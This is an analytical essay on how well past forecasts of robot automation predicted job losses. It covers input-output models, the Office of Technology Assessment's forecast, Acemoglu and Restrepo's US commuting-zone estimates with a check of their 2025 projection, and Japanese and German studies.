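Leontief pioneered input-output analysis, which, unlike a survey of robot users, can count the jobs at robot makers and their suppliers. Christ (1955), in *A Review of Input-Output Analysis*, described it as both "a vast collection of data describing our economic system" and a technique for explaining and predicting how that system behaves. The data form a table of what each industry buys from every other industry to produce a dollar's worth of output.

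A made-up economy with two industries, machinery and vehicles, shows the method. For each dollar of vehicles, vehicle makers buy 40 cents' worth of machinery. For each dollar of machinery, machinery makers buy 20 cents' worth of vehicles. Everything else goes to final demand, which means purchases by households, governments and foreign buyers, and purchases of new equipment by firms. Two equations must then hold at once:

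**Machinery output = 0.4 × vehicle output + final demand for machinery**

**Vehicle output = 0.2 × machinery output + final demand for vehicles**

If final demand is $20 million for machinery and $180 million for vehicles, the solution is an output of $100 million of machinery and $200 million of vehicles. If machinery makers need 5 workers per $1 million of output and vehicle makers need 10, the economy employs 500 people in machinery and 2,000 in vehicles.

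Now vehicle makers automate and need only 8 workers for each $1 million of output. The table shows employment first with no other change, then after vehicle makers order $23 million of new equipment, and finally after cheaper vehicles attract $23 million of extra sales, measured at the old prices.

| | Machinery output | Vehicle output | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $100 million | $200 million | 2,500 |
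| Automation, with demand unchanged | $100 million | $200 million | 2,100 |
| Also counting $23 million of new equipment | $125 million | $205 million | 2,265 |
| Also counting $23 million of extra vehicle sales | $135 million | $230 million | 2,515 |

Automation alone eliminates 400 jobs. The equipment order creates 165, some of them at vehicle makers, because machinery firms need more vehicles when they expand. The extra sales create another 250, for a net gain of 15 jobs. Without those sales, the net loss would be 235. The result therefore depends on which effects the economist includes.

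### Leontief and Duchin's model

Austrian researchers were the first to use an input-output model to estimate the economic effects of microelectronics. Fleissner, Dell'mour and Sint published the study in 1981, using Austrian tables from 1970 and 1976, according to Ayres and colleagues. They divided workers by sex and four levels of education. Leontief praised the study the next year and pointed out that nobody had done comparable work for the United States.

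Leontief and Duchin then did so in an April 1984 report and a 1986 book, *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*. They divided workers into 53 occupations, so they could follow the shift from clerks and machine operators to engineers and computer specialists. They studied manufacturing, office work, education and health care in detail. They also calculated how much new equipment firms would have to buy each year, so the model included the jobs in the third row of the example. They took other final demand, including household purchases, from outside the model.

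Leontief and Duchin compared several scenarios. In the reference scenario, firms kept using 1980 technology. In the others, they adopted computers, robots, numerically controlled machine tools and electronic office equipment, either slowly or quickly. With fast adoption, the economy needed over 11 million fewer workers (8.5 percent) in 1990 than in the reference scenario, and over 20 million fewer (11.7 percent) in 2000.

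These figures measure labour saved, not people out of work. If 20 million workers were 11.7 percent of the total, the reference economy would have needed over 170 million workers in 2000. Even after the saving, the fast scenario, which had the most automation, required over 150 million. That is more than the roughly 137 million Americans who had jobs in 2000, up from about 99 million in 1980.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment's summary of their report, Leontief and Duchin thought computers were unlikely to cause significant unemployment before the end of the century, provided that workers could move into the occupations and industries that needed them. They expected that building the new equipment would require labour and that the labour force would grow more slowly than before. The bookseller Schweitzer Online similarly summarises their book's conclusion as no dramatic unemployment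 by 2000, subject to a condition.

Leontief had sounded much gloomier in a 1982 essay for Scientific American, which may explain some of the confusion. In a passage that Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss Leontief in 1982* (2016) reproduces, he argued that computers were taking over mental work as earlier machines had taken over physical work. He wrote that labour had always been the principal factor of production, but that there were "reasons to believe human labor will not retain this status". The passage gives no date and the later model stopped at 2000, so the two are compatible, but the essay is not a summary of the model's results.

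The conclusion about unemployment was right. The US unemployment rate was about 4 percent in 2000, down from about 7.5 percent in 1984. The estimated labor savings of 20 million workers are much harder to check, because nobody can observe a US economy that kept its 1980 technology for twenty years.

Leontief and Duchin's fast scenario projected a labor saving of 11 million jobs by 1990, but that total is not a forecast about robots alone, because it also includes the effects of word processors, office computers and machine tools. If each robot displaced two jobs, the robots in use in the United States around 1990 would have displaced 74,000 jobs gross, less than 1 percent of the total.

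### The missing effect of lower prices

In 1987 Ayres and colleagues criticized both the Austrian and American models for omitting the productivity effect, the extra demand that lower prices can bring. In the example above, Leontief and Duchin's method would stop at the third row, giving a loss of 235 jobs.

How much this omission matters depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technology and Employment* (1987) describes two cases. Between 1952 and 1972, Bell Canada introduced direct dialling for long-distance calls and needed less labour for each unit of service, but output grew so much that employment rose in all four occupations that Denny and Fuss examined. Osterman found that industries that installed computers between 1972 and 1978 first cut clerks and managers, then hired more a few years later, but generally not enough to make up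 for the losses. A model that left out the effect of lower prices would have made a large error for Bell Canada and a smaller one for the industries Osterman studied.

Ayres and colleagues named other weaknesses too. An input-output model represents each industry by its average technology, which hides large differences between an automated plant and others in the same industry. Leontief and Duchin used old American tables, from 1967, 1972 and 1977, for calculations that ran to 2000. A technology's effect on a whole industry could also be smaller than the model's margin of error. This was very likely for robots in 1990, since 74,000 jobs were less than 0.1 percent of American employment.

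The Canadian economist Thomas McCurdy tried to account for the missing demand in *Employment, Income and Occupational Effects of Computer-Based Automation in Canada* (1987). He took much of his data on labour savings from Leontief and Duchin and combined an input-output model with equations for spending, income and trade. He calculated two outcomes for 1995. In one, total demand stayed at the level it would have reached without the new technology, so few displaced workers found other jobs. In the other, all displaced workers found other jobs, and their extra output became extra income and spending.

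| Effect in Canada by 1995 | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Workers displaced | 350,000 | 857,000 |
| Share of commercial employment | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| Unemployment rate if demand does not rise | +1.9 points | +4.6 points |
| Unemployment rate if displaced workers find jobs | −0.2 points | −0.5 points |
| GDP if displaced workers find jobs | +3.8% | +9.7% |

The same displacement can thus occur with much higher or slightly lower unemployment, depending on how easily people change occupations. McCurdy assumed re-employment in one case and almost ruled it out in the other, and he did not calculate which was more likely.

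If automation made Canadian firms more competitive and raised exports by 5 percent, slow adoption would add only 0.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate, even without other growth in demand. It would still displace 354,000 workers, slightly more than before, but new jobs from exports would offset most of these losses.

McCurdy also tested different baselines for measuring the effect of automation. Without new automation, his model put 1995 unemployment at only 2 percent if productivity stayed at its 1981 level, an assumption he called clearly unrealistic, and at 10.7 percent if productivity kept growing at its historical rate. He thought it most sensible to treat computers as part of the usual growth in productivity rather than an addition to it. Unemployment would then be 9.5 percent without the new technology, 11.4 percent with it if demand did not rise, and 9.3 percent with it if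 all displaced workers found new jobs. The actual rate in 1995 was about 9.5 percent, which is closer to the re-employment estimate, but a severe recession at the start of the decade makes the match weak evidence.

Leontief and Duchin's reference scenario resembles the version McCurdy rejected. Some of the labour savings they counted would have happened anyway through ordinary improvements in factories and offices, so their figure of 20 million is a poor measure of what the computer revolution added to earlier trends.

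McCurdy's figures also show that robots played a small part in the displacement. In the slow-adoption scenario, production technology displaces 193,000 of the 350,000 Canadians who lose their work, and office equipment displaces the rest. Machinists account for 115,000 of the production total, mostly because of computer-controlled machine tools and similar equipment. Computer-aided design eliminates 49,000 draughting jobs, while the new systems create 61,000 jobs for computer professionals. McCurdy's earlier article, *Some Employment, Income, and Occupational Effects of Microelectronic-Based Technical Change*, put displacement at 5 to 6 percent of the required labour force by 1990. The later study covers a narrower set of technologies, which partly explains its lower estimate for slow adoption.

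### The Office of Technology Assessment's forecast

The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1984 that the available data were not good enough to model the likely effects fully, so it made qualitative forecasts instead. It forecast that programmable automation, which included robots, computer-controlled tools and computer-aided design, would reduce manufacturing jobs, though not suddenly, and would not necessarily cause significant national unemployment in the 1980s or 1990s. Regions that depended on declining or mature industries might suffer from automation and imports combined. The agency expected use of the technology to grow faster in the 1990s than in the 1980s, and expected its makers to create fewer jobs than its users eliminated.

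The office was right about national unemployment. The unemployment rate fell substantially by 2000, and manufacturing employment declined by less than a tenth between 1980 and 2000. The forecast was cautious, since "not necessarily" allows almost any outcome, and it also assumed a strong economy. Still, it was more useful than Choate's warning of mass job losses. The result is unsurprising because there were so few robots. The United States had about one robot for every thousand workers in 2007, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics summary of research by Acemoglu and Restrepo. If each robot displaced two jobs, together they would have displaced only about 0.2 percent of the country's jobs, before counting any jobs created.

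The timing forecast was also right for robots. American factories added about 33,000 robots in the 1980s. If the stock grew at a steady rate between the trade association's estimates for the mid-1990s and 2005, it reached about 90,000 in 2000, an increase of more than 50,000 in the 1990s. The office correctly expected the makers to employ few people, partly because much of the equipment would come from abroad.

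The Office of Technology Assessment's regional warning proved the most important part of its forecast, though Ayres and Miller had been more specific about where jobs might be lost. Almost half the production workers in the main metalworking industries were in Illinois, Indiana, Michigan, Ohio, Wisconsin, New York and California. Ayres and Miller expected robots to take jobs mainly in the north central states, where plants were oldest and wages highest. They thought some displaced workers would have to move to other regions or accept worse-paid service jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo later found that employment did fall in the areas most exposed to robots. The Office was therefore right about the direction of the effect on jobs, but it had combined the effects of automation and imports and gave no figure for either, so its forecast cannot be used to work out how much of the regional damage robots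 caused.

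## The United States after 1990 and a projection to 2025

Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University later estimated how many jobs robots had eliminated in the most exposed regions and in the United States as a whole. They released a working paper in 2017 and published a revised version in 2020. In the published version, they attribute a net national loss of about 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot, to the robots that American firms added between 1993 and 2007.

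Both versions also project job losses to 2025 by applying the estimated effect per robot to a forecast of robot numbers from the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. The forecast was about right for the world, but the United States had fewer than half the robots the projection assumed. With the actual number, the same estimates imply a loss of about 600,000 jobs over the decade instead of 2 million.

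### Measuring exposure to robots

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) used a shift-share design to compare the 722 commuting zones that cover the mainland United States. Its robot counts came from the International Federation of Robotics, which surveys robot suppliers, and covered 19 industries, 13 of them in manufacturing. Its employment and wage data came from the census and a large annual government survey. The paper compared wages among people of the same sex, race, age group and education, because if robots eliminate mostly low-paid jobs, the average wage of the remaining workers can rise even if nobody gets a raise.

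Their main period runs from 1990 to 2007, ending before the recession that followed. The United States had about 0.4 robots per thousand workers in the early 1990s and 1.4 in the late 2000s. For each industry, they calculated how many robots firms added per thousand workers, then subtracted the robots that the industry would have needed just to keep pace with its output:

**Adjusted robot growth = robots added per 1990 worker − (output growth × robots per 1990 worker at the start)**

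An industry with 100,000 workers in 1990 that goes from 500 robots to 1,500 has added 10 robots per thousand workers. If its output grew by 40 percent, it would have needed 2 of those 10 to keep the same mix of robots and people, so the adjusted increase is 8. The correction rarely matters much, because the unadjusted growth in robots accounts for 96 percent of the differences between industries in the adjusted increase.

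Acemoglu and Restrepo measured robot growth by industry in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden as well as in the United States, because something peculiar to the United States could have affected both robots and jobs there. For instance, a union might win higher wages in car plants, and the carmakers might respond by buying robots and moving work elsewhere. When an industry also adopts robots quickly in the five European countries, which were all ahead of the United States in robotics, better technology is a more likely reason than an American labour dispute. Acemoglu and Restrepo left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its pattern might not apply to American firms.

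They then weighted each industry's European robot growth by that industry's share of a zone's employment in 1970, before robots were common. They used this European measure to predict each zone's exposure to American robots, and tested whether employment and wages fell where the predicted exposure was high. This method, called instrumental-variable estimation, is valid only if European robot adoption is unrelated to anything else that was harming the same American industries. A new competitor that hurt carmakers in both Europe and the United States, and pushed them all to automate, would violate this condition.

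### Results for commuting zones

Exposure rose by 0.3 to 0.7 robots per thousand workers in many parts of the country, but by 5 to 10 in parts of Texas and the old industrial Midwest. Pittsburgh, at the 75th percentile, had about one more robot per thousand workers than Omaha, at the 25th. Detroit had about nine more than West Palm Beach.

One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population with a private-sector job by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with other zones. The standard errors, which measure statistical uncertainty, were 0.09 and 0.15, so chance is unlikely to explain either result.

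To convert this into jobs per robot, Acemoglu and Restrepo note that one robot per thousand workers meant 120,000 robots nationally, or 0.6 robots per thousand people. A fall of 0.39 percentage points is 3.9 jobs per thousand people:

**3.9 jobs ÷ 0.6 robots ≈ 6 jobs per robot (net, within the zone)**

Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate of six jobs lost per robot is about three times the gross figure of two that Hunt and Hunt used in 1983. Manufacturing accounted for only about a third of the fall in employment, or roughly two jobs per robot, which is close to Hunt and Hunt's figure. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one is net of any factory jobs that robots created in the commuting zone. The other losses came from construction, shops and personal services, which lost customers when factory workers lost their pay. Hunt and Hunt did not try to estimate these losses.

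The losses fell mainly on machinists, assemblers, material handlers and welders, the kinds of workers identified in surveys from the early 1980s. Employment fell more among men (0.57 points) than among women (0.34), and the women's losses were mostly outside manufacturing. No education group gained, including people with a master's degree or doctorate. About three-quarters of those without work left the labour force, and spending on retirement and disability benefits rose. Most of the early forecasters discussed the unemployment rate, which includes only people looking for work and so would have left out most of this effect.

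### Earlier trends, imports and other machinery

Many of the exposed zones were old industrial areas that might have declined anyway, so Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether the zones that received the most robots after 1990 had already been falling behind between 1970 and 1990. They had not. The estimate for employment was 0.006 points, with a standard error of 0.07. The main result also held when the researchers split the period in two and allowed each zone its own long-run trend.

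Chinese imports are the most obvious rival explanation, since they grew rapidly in the same years. But the manufacturing industries that adopted the most robots tended to face less growth in Chinese imports, and adding imports to the calculation barely changed the estimated effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that imports lowered the employment ratio by about 1 percentage point, two and a half times the effect of robots.

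They also tested whether investment in general, rather than robots, explained the job losses. Zones whose industries invested heavily in other machinery or in computers did not lose jobs, and if anything did slightly better than the rest. The industries that bought robots did not lack customers either. Output in cars, plastics and chemicals, and metal products grew by 2 to 4 percent a year between 1992 and 2007, even as employment in robot-adopting industries fell relative to others.

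The result is more sensitive to how the comparison treats textiles, paper and printing. These industries bought few robots but lost many jobs to imports, offshoring and digital media, which makes the zones with few robots look worse. Adjusting for this is reasonable, but without the adjustment the estimated effect of robots on employment is about 30 percent smaller.

### From a local estimate to a national one

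Suppose a country has two zones of the same size. Robots eliminate 500 jobs in the first, but they also make cars cheaper and raise profits, which creates 100 jobs in each zone. The first zone has a net loss of 400 jobs and the second gains 100. Comparing the zones gives a difference of 500 jobs, although the country has lost only 300.

To estimate the jobs that a local comparison misses, Acemoglu and Restrepo built a model in which zones trade with one another and share in the profits from robots. The model needs several numbers that the comparison between zones cannot supply:

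- how much robots save (30 percent of the cost of the tasks they take over, based on Boston Consulting Group evidence)
- how much work a robot does (as much as three people, in the tasks it can perform)
- how readily buyers switch between goods from different zones (a standard figure from research on trade)
- how much of their income households spend on goods that zones trade with each other (a quarter).

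They then chose values for the two remaining unknowns, how strongly workers respond to pay and how easily the supply of robots can expand, so that the model reproduced the local results. With these values, the model gives the national effect. As a check, it also implies that the use of robots grew by 136 percent, close to the actual 139 percent.

The table compares the two versions of the study. The 2017 figures come from Acemoglu and Restrepo's summary of the working paper, and the 2017 range for national jobs per robot is calculated from their job totals.

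| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Local employment ratio | −0.37 points | −0.39 points |
| Local wages | −0.73% | −0.77% |
| Local jobs per robot (net) | 6.2 | about 6 |
| National employment ratio | −0.18 to −0.34 points | −0.2 points |
| National wages | −0.25 to −0.5% | −0.42% |
| National jobs per robot (net) | 3 to 5.6 | 3.3 |
| National jobs lost | 360,000 to 670,000 | 400,000 |

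The local estimates hardly changed between the versions. The 2017 national range was wide because it came from two forms of the model. The first allowed only for trade between zones and gave the larger losses. The second also allowed for the fall in spending at local shops and services, and gave losses about half as large. The published version uses a model like the second, so its employment figure is near the bottom of the earlier range.

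Acemoglu and Restrepo rightly advise more caution about the national figures than the local ones. They report that reasonable changes to the inputs make little difference, but those tests all use the same model. If firms respond to cheap labour over many years by inventing new kinds of work for people, the national loss would shrink, and neither the model nor a 17-year comparison would fully capture that effect.

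### Cars and robot counts

The car industry bought more robots than any other, and its share of local employment accounts for 67 percent of the variation in exposure between zones. A statistical measure of each industry's contribution to the result gives cars a weight of 50 to 90 percent. A sceptic could therefore attribute the result to other troubles in American car towns in these years, including the loss of customers to foreign carmakers.

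Acemoglu and Restrepo answered by estimating the effect of robots separately for the car industry and for all other industries. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the employment ratio by 0.46 points in the car industry estimate and 0.37 points in the estimate for other industries, a difference that was not statistically significant. The estimated effect grew when they left out the ten most exposed zones, seven of them in Michigan. They concede that other shocks to car-making areas could have influenced the results. The estimate for other industries is the most persuasive part of their reply, because a crisis among carmakers cannot easily explain job losses in zones that made plastics or metal parts. It is less precise than the car industry estimate, however, so it is stronger evidence that robots reduced employment than of how much they reduced it.

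The robot data are weak in several places. Nobody counted the robots in each commuting zone, so exposure is always an estimate. The federation did not divide American robots by industry until 2004, so Acemoglu and Restrepo scaled up the figures for 2004 to 2007 to represent the whole period. About 30 percent of robots had no recorded industry, and they distributed these among industries in the same proportions as the rest. The American figures also include Canada and Mexico, though the United States made up over 90 percent of the combined market.

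Most of these gaps do not affect the European measure, on which the method depends. Filling in the American figures a different way changed the local estimate only from 0.39 to 0.40 points. Exposed zones also had more robot integrators, the companies that install and program robots, which suggests that the predictions put the robots in roughly the right places. An error in the total count would matter more. If the country had added a tenth more robots than the federation reported, each robot would have eliminated about a tenth fewer jobs.

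Acemoglu and Restrepo also found similar results when they allowed for imports from Mexico, offshoring, and exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea. The export test is important because foreign factories with many robots could have taken sales from American ones, in which case robots abroad would have caused the American job losses.

### Weaker effects after 2007

Extending the study period from 1990–2007 to 1990–2014 reduces the estimated effect of robots on employment but increases the effect on wages. Over the longer period, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the local employment ratio by 0.25 percentage points instead of 0.39, and wages by 1.1 percent instead of 0.77. Adding up the local effects gives a loss of 756,000 jobs by 2007 and 720,000 by 2014, although firms added 60,000 robots in between. Either those later robots eliminated no jobs on balance, or some of the earlier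 losses reversed. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that losses reversed because wages kept falling and employers began to hire again. The cause is hard to identify because the longer period also includes a deep recession and a recovery.

A more recent study of commuting zones, *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026), found an effect in the opposite direction for older workers. It follows robot adoption to 2016 and finds that greater exposure went with higher employment in this group and fewer applications for federal disability benefits. Acemoglu and Restrepo had found greater use of such benefits in the earlier period. A recovery in car towns does not seem to explain the new result, which stays nearly the same after allowing for changes in local car industry employment. The result also holds with a measure based only on the robots that American firms added between 2010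 and 2016. But older workers are a minority of the workforce, and total employment could have fallen in the same places.

According to *Does robotization affect job quality* (2022), studies of European regions, including Germany, do not find the job losses seen in the United States either. The effect of robots on jobs evidently varies by place and decade, which is a problem for any projection that applies the American effect from 1990 to 2007 to the ten years after 2015.

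### The Boston Consulting Group scenario

The consulting firm BCG published its forecast in 2015. It examined the tasks in 21 industries in 25 exporting countries, along with the cost and performance of five common kinds of robot installation. It estimated how quickly firms would adopt each kind in each industry and country, for more than 2,600 combinations.

The forecast assumed that firms would start buying robots in large numbers once human labour cost 15 percent more than a robot doing the same work. Zinser, Rose and Sirkin, in *How Robots Will Redefine Competitiveness*, reported that an American welder cost about $25 an hour and a welding robot about $8. The price of a complete spot-welding system for an American car plant had fallen from $182,000 in 2005 to $133,000 in 2014, and they expected it to fall to about $103,000 by 2025. On this basis, the world's stock of 1.4 million robots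 would grow by around 10 percent a year, compared with 2 to 3 percent previously, and pass 4 million by 2025. Annual shipments would rise from about 200,000 in 2014 to more than 500,000, or more than 700,000 in an aggressive scenario.

These forecasts were good because, unlike the American robot specialists of the early 1980s, the consultants predicted a boom that happened. The world had 5 million robots in 2025, and firms installed more than 600,000 that year, a figure between the two scenarios. The stock grew by at least 12 percent a year, slightly faster than the consultants expected.

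### The projection for American jobs

Acemoglu and Restrepo applied their estimates to the aggressive scenario, in which the world stock of robots would quadruple by 2025. They calculated that this would add 5.25 robots per thousand American workers. In the 2017 version, the employment ratio would be 0.94 to 1.76 percentage points lower by 2025, and wage growth over the decade would be 1.3 to 2.6 percent lower. The 2020 version puts these reductions at about 1 percentage point and 2 percent, or 0.6 percentage points and 1 percent in the more conservative scenario, in which the world stock would almost triple.

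They presented these figures as what would follow if robots spread as predicted, and did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also pointed out that even the aggressive scenario would affect a fairly small fraction of American jobs, and that their results did not support the idea that technology would make most jobs disappear.

The calculation assumed that the American stock would quadruple, growing exactly as fast as the world's. Quadrupling a stock adds three times the original amount, so an increase of 5.25 robots per thousand workers implies a rise from 1.75 to 7. With the 120 million workers implied by the earlier conversion, the stock would grow from about 210,000 robots to 840,000.

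According to the International Federation of Robotics, the United States had 393,700 robots in 2024. The actual increase was therefore:

**(393,700 − 210,000) ÷ 120 million workers ≈ 1.5 robots per thousand workers**

The table applies the 2020 estimates to both increases. The employment and wage figures in the last column are calculated from the number of robots, because nobody has measured the effect of these particular robots.

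| | Aggressive scenario for 2025 | Actual robot numbers |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | 5.6 million | 5 million (2025) |
| US stock | 840,000 | 393,700 (2024) |
| US increase per thousand workers | 5.25 | 1.5 |
| Implied change in the US employment ratio | −1.05 points | −0.3 points |
| Implied change in US wages | −2.2% | −0.6% |
| Implied net job loss at 3.3 jobs per robot | 2.1 million | 600,000 |

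The missing data for 2025 make little difference. Firms in all of the Americas installed 50,000 robots in 2024. Even if the United States had added that many in 2025 and scrapped none, the increase would be just under 2 per thousand workers. The starting figure is also approximate. Acemoglu and Restrepo's data suggest about 230,000 robots in 2014, which would reduce the increase to 1.4. The American workforce has grown well beyond 120 million, so the increase per thousand current workers is smaller still.

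Most of the error came from the American share. If the US stock had grown in proportion to the actual world stock, it would have reached about 750,000. The world stock did not quadruple, which explains about 90,000 of the shortfall of 446,000. The other 356,000, or 80 percent, arose because American firms bought robots more slowly than firms elsewhere. The conservative scenario underestimated the world stock by about a million robots, yet the increase it implied for the United States, about 3 robots per thousand workers, was twice the actual increase.

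According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025), annual robot installations in Asia and Australia tripled, from 134,000 in 2014 to 402,000 in 2024. In the Americas they rose from 33,000 to 50,000, but were lower in 2024 than in 2018. The Americas received about 11 percent of the robots installed worldwide from 2015 to 2024. The US share of the world's robot stock fell from about 15 percent to 8 percent.

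The consultants' forecast by country was less wrong than this suggests. In *Industries and Economies Leading the Robotics Revolution*, Zinser, Rose and Sirkin expected China and the United States together to receive about half of all robots shipped over the decade. In 2024 the two countries had 51 percent of the world's robot stock, most of it less than ten years old. China alone had 43 percent, so a forecast for the pair could be accurate and still be of little use for predicting robot use in American factories.

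The forecasters expected more from the United States, which they classed as a fast adopter, along with China and Japan, partly because its employers paid high wages and could dismiss workers cheaply. They expected robots to do 30 to 45 percent of factory tasks in some of these countries by 2025. Low dismissal costs evidently did not produce an American boom. Acemoglu and Restrepo give more weight to ageing. They argue that firms in Germany, Japan and South Korea turned to robots because middle-aged production workers were becoming scarce, while the American workforce aged more slowly. The Commerce Department had made a similar argument about labour shortages to explain the slow growth of the 1980s.

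The implied loss of 600,000 jobs is uncertain. Under the 2017 estimates, the robots added since 2015 would have lowered the employment ratio by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, or up to about a million jobs. Under the national estimate for 1990 to 2014, 0.15 points for each robot per thousand workers, the loss would be about 0.2 points, or 430,000 jobs. Even that is too high if the effect continued to weaken after 2014. The official employment ratio was close to 60 percent in both 2015 and 2025, but other changes over the decade, including a pandemic, could easily have hidden an effect this small.

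## Japan and Germany, the early heavy users

Economists who studied Japan and Germany found no overall loss of jobs from robots, although these countries should have suffered the largest losses if robots affected jobs everywhere as they did in the United States. By Tani's figures, Japan had 7.5 robots per thousand factory employees in 1985, when the United States had about 1. West Germany had only 1.2, but it pulled well ahead of the United States in the 1990s. In Germany, robots eliminated factory jobs at about the American rate, but service firms added as many. In Japan, the industries and places where robots became cheapest gained jobs relative to the rest.

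Between 1980 and 1985, Japan's stock of industrial robots rose from 14,250 to 93,000, while the number of paid factory workers grew by a million, to 12.4 million. West German factories had only 8,800 robots in 1985, yet they lost about 840,000 employees over the same five years. These totals can't isolate the effect of robots, but they show that the country with more robots doesn't always lose more jobs.

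### Forecasts of Japan's robot stock

Akira Tani, who worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, forecast the number of more capable robots in Japanese manufacturing in *Future Penetration of Advanced Industrial Robots in the Japanese Manufacturing Industry* (1987). These robots could repeat a motion that a worker had taught them, follow numerical instructions or respond to sensors.

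Tani assumed that firms choose between robots and workers according to what each costs. From Japanese data for 1980 to 1985, he estimated a relationship that amounts to:

**Robots per worker = constant × (annual wage ÷ robot price)³·⁵**

A 10 percent fall in the robot price relative to wages raises the number of robots per worker by about 45 percent. Tani combined this with a learning curve, in which each doubling of the number of robots ever produced lowers the price by 9.6 percent. Lower prices increase sales and production, which lowers prices further. The forecast depends heavily on wage growth, because a small rise in wages starts the same cycle.

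The table compares Tani's results with two other forecasts he reported. One came from fitting an S-shaped curve to past growth, and the other from the Japanese robot association, which had surveyed robot users.

| Forecast of advanced robots in Japan | 1990 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Tani's main model, wages rising 2% a year | 154,000 | 365,000 |
| Same model, wages flat | 86,000 | 118,000 |
| Same model, wages rising 4% a year | 282,000 | 1,184,000 |
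| Tani's alternative model, without a wage assumption | 104,000 | 155,000 |
| S-shaped curve | under 142,000 | under 142,000 |
| Japanese robot association | 162,000 | 327,000 |

Japan's actual stock in 1995 was probably about 390,000 robots of all kinds. *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* (2000), a journal's summary of United Nations figures, gives a stock of just over 410,000 for 1998. It also implies that Japan added about 10,000 robots in 1994, after subtracting those scrapped. If the stock kept growing at that pace until 1997, it was about 390,000 in 1995.

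This total covers more kinds of machine than Tani's forecast did. Tani estimated that the advanced types made up roughly 60 percent of Japanese robots in 1985. If that share did not fall, Japan had between 234,000 and 390,000 advanced robots in 1995. Tani's main forecast and the robot association's forecast both fall in that range. The S-shaped curve fitted the past data almost perfectly, but it gave a ceiling far below that range.

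The match is less exact because Tani assumed that a robot lasts seven years, while the later statistics allow for a longer life, so his method would have counted fewer robots from the same sales. The forecast was also imprecise. Changing the assumed wage growth by two percentage points moved the 1995 result from 118,000 to almost 1.2 million, and Tani concluded that the model was too sensitive to wages. Each of the model's equations was based on six years of data.

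The forecast was also wrong about when the growth would come. In Tani's main model, the stock more than doubles between 1990 and 1995, but the actual boom was larger than Tani expected and ended sooner. Japanese firms installed over 60,000 robots in 1990, about three-quarters of the world total, and then cut back sharply in a recession. By 1994 they were installing fewer than 30,000 a year. In 1998 they scrapped more robots than they bought, and the United Nations expected the stock to shrink to under 370,000 by 2002.

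### Forecasts of Japanese jobs

In *Social Benefits of CIM* (computer-integrated manufacturing), Mori (1987), another researcher at the Austrian institute, used what Japanese firms were willing to pay for robots to estimate how much labour each one replaced. A firm minimising its costs will buy robots until another yen spent on them saves as much labour as another yen spent on wages would buy. Robot prices, wages and the number of robots in use therefore give an estimate of how many workers firms thought a robot was worth.

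Mori calculated that one robot did the work of 1.35 people in 1984. The figure was 1.82 in electrical machinery and 0.90 in general machinery. The robot association's survey of factories gave an average of 1.51, after allowing for the number of shifts. Mori assumed that a robot costs its owner 25 percent of the original investment each year, and a rate of 33 percent would raise the 1.35 estimate to about 1.8. These are all gross figures, and they are somewhat lower than the two jobs per robot that Hunt and Hunt assumed for the United States. One reason may be that the Japanese association counted simple manipulators as robots.

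Mori did not forecast the stock of robots or the number of lost jobs. *Macroeconomic effects of robotization in Japan* (1989), a later article that used the same kind of model, looked ahead to 2000 and concluded that the best level of robot use for the economy would affect around 10 percent of Japanese manufacturing workers. Unemployment might still not become a serious problem, because policies to keep everyone employed would cost the economy relatively little.

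The 10 percent figure was probably about twice the actual displacement. Japan had roughly 390,000 robots in 2000, a number between the United Nations' figures for 1998 and 2002. If each robot displaced 1.35 to 1.8 jobs, together they would have displaced 530,000 to 700,000 jobs gross, or 4 to 6 percent of the 1985 factory workforce. To reach 10 percent, each robot would have had to replace more than three people. However, the article described an optimum rather than a prediction, so the gap may only mean that firms bought fewer robots than was optimal in the model.

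Its judgement about unemployment is harder to score. The Japanese unemployment rate rose from about 2 percent in 1990 to nearly 5 percent in 2000. Robots are an unlikely cause, because most of the rise came after firms had halved their robot purchases.

Saito and Nakamura (1989) made the most specific forecast of robots' effect on Japanese jobs. They weighed the labour that robots saved against the jobs created by firms' investment in them, and predicted a net loss of 23,000 jobs between 1985 and 1990. That was about 0.2 percent of factory employment, over five years when Japan installed more robots than any country had before. Such a small effect can't be observed directly, but they were right to expect nothing like the mass displacement that American writers had predicted. Later research suggests that the net effect may even have been positive.

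### Cheaper robots and Japanese employment

Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), in *Robots and Employment*, studied Japan from 1978 to 2017. They could not copy Acemoglu and Restrepo's American study exactly, because it predicted American robot adoption from adoption in countries that were further ahead in adopting robots, and no country was ahead of Japan. They instead used the average price of robots for each application, such as welding or assembly, which they calculated from the Japanese robot association's records of the number and value of robots sold.

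Industries use very different mixes of robots. In 1982 makers of cars and other transport equipment spent 46 percent of their robot budgets on welding robots and 7 percent on assembly robots, while electrical firms spent 3 percent and 76 percent. Adachi and colleagues used each industry's early mix to calculate the average robot price it faced. If welding robots become 10 percent cheaper and other prices stay the same, that average falls by almost 5 percent for transport equipment makers but by only 0.3 percent for electrical firms.

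Welding robots became cheaper more steadily than assembly robots, partly because manufacturers replaced hydraulic drives with electric motors. The researchers tested whether industries with larger falls in robot prices added or cut workers relative to other industries. They accounted for imports, production abroad, computer investment and changes in the age, sex and education of the workforce.

A 1 percent fall in robot prices was associated with 1.54 percent more robots and 0.44 percent more employment. Employment rose among high-school and university graduates, women, workers under 35, and those over 50.

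Adachi and colleagues attribute the result to the productivity effect. A 1 percent fall in the robot price was associated with a 0.62 percent rise in output. It was also associated with a 0.26 percent fall in output prices, but only when the researchers excluded electrical machinery, for which the price data were poor. Sales evidently grew enough to outweigh the replacement of workers.

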